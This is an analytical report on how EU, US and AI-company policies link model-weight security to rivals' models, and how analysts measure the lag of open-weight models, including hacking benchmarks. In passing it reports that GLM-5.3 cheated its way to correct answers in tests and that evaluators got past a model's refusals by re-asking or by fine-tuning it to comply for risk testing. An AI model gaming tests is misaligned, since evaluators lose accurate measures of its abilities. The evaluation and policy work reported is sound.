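| P | 2 × 10^26 | 146 | Yes | No |
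| Q | 9 × 10^25 | 156 | No | Yes |

P was expensive but is worse than a model anyone can download. By the Bureau's reasoning, nobody has a motive to steal it, yet the US rule would have controlled it. The rule would not have controlled Q, which is well ahead of every open model. The EU's test sorts all three models consistently with the Bureau's argument, at least if the index is a fair guide to what a thief wants.

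The EU's exemption covers more models as open models improve. In Raschka's tally, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leader by December 2026. GPT-5 was 16 months old by then, so it was almost certainly less capable overall than that open-weight model. If so, a company holding GPT-5's weights would no longer have to guard them under Commitment 6.

It is less certain that Kimi K2.5 itself could have exempted other models. The open model in the comparison must have systemic risk, and Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 is below the 10^25 training operations at which the EU presumes such risk. A developer whose model was less capable than Kimi K2.5 would first have to show that Kimi K2.5 had systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

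## How company safety frameworks adjust security to competitors

The leading AI companies have written their own policies on catastrophic risk, and those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all include clauses that let the security of the company's models depend partly on other companies' models. The EU and US texts compare models only by capability or training compute. The company clauses also compare security, so a developer may protect its models less if its rivals' security is weak, or have to protect them more if its rivals have strong security or are far behind.

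### How rivals can lower Google's security

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google recommends a security level for each of five critical capabilities.

| What the model can do | Level | Why not higher |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low or moderate resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it helps most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
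| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the harm, so more security is probably not worth its cost to innovation |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | The acceleration comes from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
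| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI | 4 | No reason given; Google accepts that the cost to innovation may be substantial |

Even the highest of these is below SL5, which METR's template policy in effect asks for when a model can automate AI research.

Google describes its security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says it may often exceed them itself. But its framework also lets Google go below them in two ways, based on what other developers do.

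One way is to compare a model's security with that of similar models at other companies. When Google decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, its framework calls for either the recommended security level or another level that Google judges adequate, such as one that matches or exceeds the security of models elsewhere with similar capabilities or risks. Suppose Google builds a model that can automate a research team's work, for which it recommends level 4, while two rivals guard similar models at level 3. Google could then treat level 3 as adequate. The framework doesn't specify whether Google should match the best-guarded rival, the worst-guarded one or the average. Google might also have to guess how well rivals guard their models, since companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret.

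Google can also lower the recommendation itself when "publicly available" models with weaker security are about as capable. If those are open-weight models, a thief can download them. But Google doesn't define "publicly available", and it could also cover a closed model that the public uses through a service. A thief would still have to steal that model's weights, so Google's claim that better security would bring little benefit holds only if those weights are fairly easy to steal.

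(Google can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, in which case there is nothing left to guard.)

The framework doesn't require Google to announce that it has used either comparison. Google aims to inform governments when a model with a critical capability poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it presumably wouldn't consider a model such a risk after judging its security adequate.

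When Google decides how to secure a model's weights, it allows comparison with rivals for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and also for AI research. When it decides whether a model is safe to deploy, it considers for the first three risks whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Its list of deployment considerations for AI research omits this, perhaps because a model that could undermine its own developer's work is no safer when a rival has a similar one.

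Google has so far raised its published security levels, with version 3.1 moving the three misuse capabilities to level 2+. But it believes its recommendations will be effective only if all frontier developers apply them, and says they are otherwise "of limited social utility". It repeats this point for level 4, the most expensive level.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The plans and the recommendations differ most in how well they would protect the weights of the most capable models.

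| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | At least its current standard, ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate AI research, or dramatically accelerate it | Ambitious research projects on security; logging and AI monitoring of all critical development work | Roughly SL4 |

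Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires much less security than RAND's SL4. Since May 2025, ASL-3 has not required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a foreign state, whereas even RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an employee with sensitive access. Anthropic said it excluded these threats because few employees could steal a model, and because the weapons threat involves large numbers of users, who are more likely to get around a model's refusals than to obtain stolen weights.

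Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation for known weapons but does not guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for new weapons. For automated research, it "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. It could do so and still fall well short of SL4 if other companies are further behind.

The SL4 recommendation is also relative, in an unusual way, because Anthropic would base security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers under a common regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This is presumably because a company bound by the same rules would keep a stolen model under similar safeguards, so the theft would do less harm.

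If all the leading American companies joined a regime, each could stop treating the others as likely thieves, but it would still have to guard against criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. The required level of security would probably not fall much unless the most capable states joined too. The ability to detect violations would also be important, since a company willing to steal weights might ignore the regime's other rules.

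### When Anthropic has to wait

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would have to do more because of its rivals' position. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

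Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, companies' compute and the efficiency of their methods each normally triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. For the weights, this would probably require SL4, not just research into better security. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

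In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, again delaying as needed, but this duty lapses if even one of them cannot make that argument.

The third applies to less capable models too. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

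The first two cases leave a large gap between them, because the appendix doesn't require any delay when Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that its competitors are safe. For example, a rival might be a month behind and have poor security, or keep its security so secret that nobody can judge it. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, and it clarified in its April 2026 update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

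The duty that comes with a lead is also easier to end than to start. It starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads, and it is unclear how Anthropic could get such evidence about models its rivals keep secret. The duty ends once Anthropic stops believing it leads, and the policy sets no standard of evidence for that change. If Anthropic is unsure how advanced its rivals' models are, the duty doesn't apply.

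A delay also shrinks the lead that made it necessary. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs a year to reach SL4, its rivals will catch up when it is about a third of the way through the work. It could then resume with its weights still poorly protected. But a rival's closed model doesn't help a thief who can't get it. The EU's Code is stricter here, because its exemption requires a better model that anyone can download. Anthropic's clause makes more sense as a way to limit how far it falls behind competitors than as a measure of what a thief would gain.

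These conditions may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told US financial regulators it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy applies the term "highly capable" to individual models, but a rate of progress describes a series of models, so it isn't obvious which model would be the first to count as highly capable.

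The threshold is hard to apply even with inside information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

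Even if Anthropic has a highly capable model or will soon have one, it probably can't show that its competitors won't soon have one too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same essay, he estimated that they are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If these gaps are typical, and "soon" includes the next few months, the duty to delay because of a lead will seldom apply.

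Anthropic nevertheless put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident. He said the company could wait longer if its progress by January was not good enough, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. If its lead was three months, the delay used up half of it. This suggests that a company may do more than its written duties require, although outsiders cannot count on it.

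### Going ahead because others have

The policy also allows rivals' models to count in favour of going ahead. A developer may accept that its model's absolute risk, which is the whole risk it poses regardless of other models, is high. It can still argue that the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the danger others already create, is low. Anthropic could, for example, use this argument to defend keeping a model at ASL-3 on the grounds that rivals protect equally dangerous models no better.

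Anthropic attaches conditions to this argument. If it judges that the absolute risk from the industry's AI is high, and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must address four things in its published risk report:

- how its models and precautions compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models or developing better ones
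- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it and only inform the board and the trust.

These conditions make it harder to lower standards quietly, but they still depend on Anthropic's own judgement of whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison plays a "major" role. Anthropic may also redact the public report, including to protect confidential business information, which a comparison with competitors' security might well contain. An outside reviewer must see the redacted parts if the report covers highly capable models and the redactions are significant, but this review isn't automatic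 for less capable models.

Anthropic says the versions of its policy from 2023 to 2025 committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what other frontier developers did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy paired capability levels with the safety and security measures needed at each. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

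The old commitment allowed exceptions in response to competitors. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader exception in a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

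Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee, treats such language as important in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite. He argues that people thought the policy bound the company more tightly than it did, and expects some of them to be upset by the move away from hard commitments.

That defence is partly right, since the earlier versions were never fully independent of competitors. But the default has changed. The 2024 text required Anthropic to meet the high standard unless it invoked the exception, while the current one requires this only in the situations listed in the appendix. If a rival is close behind with poor or unknown security, the new appendix doesn't require a pause, whereas the old policy called for one until Anthropic either put the safeguards in place or publicly invoked its exception.

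### OpenAI's clause and the burden of proof

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a clause resembling Anthropic's old footnote. If another developer released a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower the safeguards it required for that capability. The framework's safeguards include security controls as well as measures against misuse.

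OpenAI set stricter conditions than Google does. Before lowering its safeguards in response to another developer's release, it had to confirm rigorously that the release had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they were. The requirement to remain more protective was meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which companies take turns lowering their standards.

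The table sorts the three companies' clauses by direction.

| Clause | What happens elsewhere | Effect on the company | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowering security** | | | |
| Google: similar security | Rivals guard similar models below the recommended level | It may guard its own at their level | Its own assessment |
| Google: similar capability | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | It may lower the recommended level | Its own assessment |
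| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Rigorous confirmation |
| Anthropic: marginal risk | Others' models already pose much of the risk | It may go ahead despite high absolute risk | Its own assessment, with disclosure |
| Anthropic: common regime | Possible thieves accept credible safety rules | The recommended level may fall | Not specified |
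| **Raising security** | | | |
| Anthropic: in the lead | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | It must contain the risk, delaying if needed | Clear evidence |
| Anthropic: careful rivals | All rivals at that level can show they are safe | It must match them, delaying if needed | Strong evidence |
| Anthropic: better measures | A rival adopts an affordable improvement | It must make an effort to match it | Strong evidence |

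Only Anthropic has clauses that raise its duties, but the evidence a clause requires matters as much as whether it raises or lowers them. Companies usually know little about each other's best models or security. OpenAI can't lower its safeguards without confirmation, so they stay high when it lacks that information. Anthropic has no extra duty to delay under the first two of its raising clauses when it lacks the information. Google can lower its security based on its own assessment, and doesn't specify how sure it must be.

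### What one company's security achieves alone

The companies justify these clauses mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic wrote in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

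A simple example shows how far the argument applies to weights. Suppose three companies have equally capable closed models, and a thief tries to steal all three. Weak security gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, and strong security reduces this to 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least one model is

1 − (the chance that all three attempts fail)

| Companies with strong security | Chance that the thief gets a model | Reduction from the latest improvement |
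|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | |
| One | 76% | 11 points |
| Two | 55% | 21 points |
| All three | 14% | 41 points |

Improving security achieves the least for the first company to do it and the most for the last. This supports Google's view that its recommendations have limited value unless the whole field adopts them. It also supports both of Anthropic's conditions for delay. When all its rivals are well protected, Anthropic's security makes a large difference. When Anthropic is the only company with a highly capable model, improving its security reduces the chance of theft from 50% to 5%, because there is no other such model to steal.

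The same numbers are evidence against Google's other idea, that matching rivals' security can be enough. Two companies with weak security give the thief a 75% chance of getting a model. If Google adds a third model with equally weak security, the chance rises by 12.5 points to 87.5%. With strong security, it would rise by only 1.25 points. A company can therefore match its rivals' security and still add risk. A third target as weak as the others would add no risk if the thief had the resources for only one attempt, but that seems a poor description of the state agencies that RAND expects to mount many operations a year.

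Anthropic's argument is also weaker because it is mostly about pausing, while companies can do much security work during training. Encrypting its weights doesn't by itself make a company fall behind. Strong security does slow research, though, and sometimes requires a delay, as Anthropic's recent decision shows. The argument is strongest for SL4 and above, where the work is slow and expensive, and weak for ordinary, inexpensive measures.

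*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason to think that one company's example can have a larger effect than the table suggests. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If security spreads in the same way, the first company's improvement is worth more than 11 points because it makes improvements at a second and third company more likely. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure also works against responsible practices, and that the effect works best for a leading company, which speeds up the whole field by being ahead. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and a practice that attracts staff may be cheaper to copy than SL4.

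Others in the industry doubt that companies can solve the problem alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the leading American developers increasingly agreed a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for limiting the pace. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules and safeguards. Anthropic's policy likewise says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers.

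Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an essay from the research group AI Futures Project, objects that even a coordinated American slowdown would probably be too short. Lifland thinks making the risks very small requires many years and the American lead over China is far shorter, so an international agreement is likely to be necessary. If that is right, Anthropic's clause about being in the lead can give the company time for security work that takes a few months, but not for work that takes longer than its lead.

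## Measuring the distance to open-weight models

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in 2026 range from almost nothing to ten months. Part of that spread reflects real changes during the year, but much of it comes from which skills were tested, whether developers could practise for the tests, and how analysts treated uncertainty in the scores.

### How Epoch AI calculates the gap

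The models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have usually taken different tests, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. In May 2026, Epoch AI used the index to estimate how far open models had lagged since the start of the year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took these steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
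2. Compare it with the models that led the index at earlier dates.
3. Find the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better than this open model.
4. Count the days since then.

The average of these delays is the lag.

The word "significantly" refers to the statistical uncertainty in the models' scores. A model might have done better or worse on a different selection of tests, so Epoch recalculates the whole index many times, each time using a random sample of its benchmark scores in which some scores appear more than once and others not at all. If the open model beats a past leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.

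By this test, open models were four months behind on average. The figure rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

The gap in points is simpler to calculate. Epoch subtracts the best open model's score from the best overall score on each day and averages the differences. The average gap is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch likens this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, which makes a gap of four months seem rather short.

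### One day in May

The choice of test changes the measured distance, as the scores for a single day show. On 1 May 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch's table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3). Its lag depends on the most recent leader it had caught up with.

| Most recent leader that Kimi K2.6 had caught up with | ECI (interval) | Last day before a better model came out | Lag on 1 May 2026 |
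|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | 17 November 2025 | 5.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 (150.8–161.4) | 10 December 2025 | 4.7 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 (150.2–162.8) | 4 February 2026 | 2.8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 (153.1–164.2) | 18 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

If catching up with a past leader requires a higher best estimate, Kimi K2.6 has caught up only with GPT-5, and the lag is 5.4 months. Under the 5% test, it counts as level with a past leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the samples, even if it scores lower. Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points below Gemini 3 Pro and less than three below GPT-5.2 Pro. If it passes the test against both, the lag falls to 2.8 months or less.

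The intervals in the table don't show which row is right. Kimi K2.6's interval overlaps with all the others, and even with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which led the index that day with 159.4. This overlap doesn't mean there was no lag, because the errors in the scores seem to be correlated. All the intervals extend much further up than down, which suggests that a different selection of tests would often raise the leading models' scores together. This is why Epoch compares two models within the same sample.

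Epoch's test treats an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. The less certain the open model's score is, the harder that is to show, so an open model with few published results can seem to catch up sooner. This is reasonable for describing a trend but poorly suited to an open-weight exemption. The EU's Code exempts a closed model only if it is inferior to an open one, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.6. The six-month version is closer to the Code's wording. A regulator who wanted to be confident that a closed model was worse could require the open model to score higher in 95% of the samples, which would probably make the lag longer than six months.

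The gap between two models on the index can also change even if neither model does. In Epoch AI's figures from October 2025, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, was 10.4 points behind GPT-5. In the May 2026 figures it was 7.8 points behind, presumably because Epoch had added test results and recalculated the scores. A rule requiring strong security for models at least 10 points ahead of that version of R1 would have covered GPT-5 under the first set of figures but not the second.

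In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023, so the gap seems to have grown slightly by the following spring. The leading closed models have since improved considerably. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026 without taking the lead (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An open model would have needed about 166 by then to be only 8 points behind.

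### Gaps in particular skills

Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on this index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

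A lag in months can be misleading when the leaders improve in jumps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's hacking index. After a jump like that, the lag grows by a day every day until an open model makes a similar jump. In mid-October, an open model just short of Mythos Preview would have had a lag of about six months, and so would a far less dangerous one that had only just matched the previous leader.

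The measured gap also depends on the length of the task. AISI's July 2026 comparison put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, using very different tests for the two. Each short task covers a specific skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI used 70 of these tasks, with difficulty ranging from people with some technical background to experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at every level of difficulty.

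The best-documented long test is the 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5.

DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a larger difference. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even at release.

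AISI can't tell whether the models stall because a particular step is too hard or because they can't sustain a long plan. The answer affects who would gain from stealing a better model. If the problem is planning, a skilled criminal group can plan the attack itself and use the open model for individual steps, so it would gain less from stealing a closed model. An amateur needs a model that can carry out the whole attack, so the longer lag is the relevant one for amateurs.

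AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking narrowed while Epoch's general gap grew slightly. The trends may differ because the two organisations use different tests and methods, but the gap can also shrink in one skill while it grows in others.

### Public and private tests

If open developers focus more on popular benchmarks, as Lambert suspects, their models should lag further behind closed ones on private tests, whose questions are secret. One way to check is to divide each benchmark's scores with marks about five percentage points apart and count the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each mark. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

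Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such comparisons, open models in spring 2026 were 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. By this measure the gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out and has grown since on both kinds of test.

Practice on public tests is probably only part of the explanation. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, but a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some developers of closed models have also had access to supposedly private questions, as OpenAI had with the mathematics test FrontierMath. Both problems make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

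CAISI avoids the hosting problem by running open models on cloud servers that it sets up itself. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two with questions that are not public. It judged the model about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

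Two tests of software engineering show where much of the disagreement comes from. SWE-bench Verified is a public test in which models fix reported problems in well-known programs. PortBench is CAISI's private test, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | 79% | 60% |
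| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 74% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points behind on the private one, PortBench. At least part of the increase is probably because PortBench separates strong models better, since Opus 4.6, a closed model, also went from 2 points behind GPT-5.5 to 18. Training towards public tests could explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro fell further behind Opus 4.6, from 5 points to 16.

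CAISI found a similar pattern in its later assessment of GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found that it performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

To combine its tests, CAISI borrows a method from exam research. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates an ability θ for the model and a difficulty δ for the task such that

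chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

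CAISI's figure for the lag compares Chinese models with American ones, not open models with closed ones. This distinction has mattered little so far because the strongest Chinese models have mostly been open-weight. It would matter more if the leading Chinese developers started keeping their best weights secret.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger open models came out in the summer of 2026. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models.

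| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that the model turned into full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

(GLM-5.2's score here is two or three points higher than in CAISI's separate report on it.)

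Average scores leave out some of the results that would matter most to an attacker. Kimi K3 never gained full control in the exploit test, so a thief who stole a leading closed model would get an ability that Kimi K3 didn't show at all. In the network attack, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success. The closed models' lead on that test was mostly in reliability, and an attacker can partly make up for poor reliability by running the model more often. Repeated attempts would be harder against a real company, because the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

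Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By the company's figures, it had almost closed the gap in hacking. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored at launch. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) points out that it did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests.

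Outside testers also saw a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The AI security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model reverse-engineered them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

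Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with their company's Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and found that both models are strong at building complete exploits on their own. They had expected this ability to spread, and it took about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but it presumably has little commercial reason to exaggerate how good a free rival is.

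GLM-5.3 was level with a leading closed model on CyberGym, about four months behind in first showing a particular dangerous ability, and six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. None of these figures is obviously wrong. The most useful measure for deciding how to secure weights is probably the gap in the specific ability that a rule is meant to keep from thieves, as long as testers also measure how reliably each model can use that ability.

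### Errors that shrink or widen the gap

Epoch says its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because of training towards public tests. Cheating during a test can also make the gap look too small. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such cheating in Irregular's tests. If testers miss it, they credit the model with skills it may not have.

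Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out what a model can do, can bias the measured gap in either direction, depending on which model it affects more. Refusals had little effect on AISI's results for open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

OpenAI went much further when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers tested how dangerous a capable, hostile user could make the larger model. They trained it to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using challenges in a coding environment. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models.

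Even after this training, the model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. It was slightly ahead of existing open models in parts of biology but did not advance the open-weight frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The results are now out of date, since Kimi K2.6 was nearly 11 ECI points ahead of the larger gpt-oss model by the end of April 2026. The method still suits a security rule better than most later comparisons do, because it measured dangerous skills after the kind of retraining a thief could do. But it is expensive, and few outside testers could repeat it for every new open model.

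The measured gap also depends on how many tokens the models can use. Testers usually give each model the same number, and a tight limit makes the gap look too small because it stops the stronger model before it can pull ahead. If AISI had ended its network attack at step 11, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would have looked equally good. AISI checked its short tasks for this problem by allowing 20 times as many tokens on a larger set of tasks, and the open models still matched the same closed models as before.

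For an attacker with little money, equal token limits can instead make the gap look too large, because open models are often cheaper to run. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times. That helps only if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls. (A thief would pay for computing power and not Anthropic's list price, so the difference in cost for stolen weights might be smaller.)

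Finally, Epoch's data leaves out some models because it scores only those with enough public test results. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026 but had no score in Epoch's May table. If it was better than Kimi K2.6, the true gap was smaller than Epoch's estimate. Missing closed models make the gap look too small. This is probably the larger error, because leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

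## Estimating a lead over models that rivals have not disclosed

A developer can test its own unreleased model, but usually only its rivals' released ones. It therefore measures its lead by comparing its latest work with work that its rivals finished some time ago. This is a problem for clauses that count all of competitors' models, including undisclosed ones, such as Anthropic's duty to delay when it has "clear evidence" that it leads. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a clause applies. The EU's exemption avoids the problem because it considers only models that the public can download.

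### How long models stay hidden

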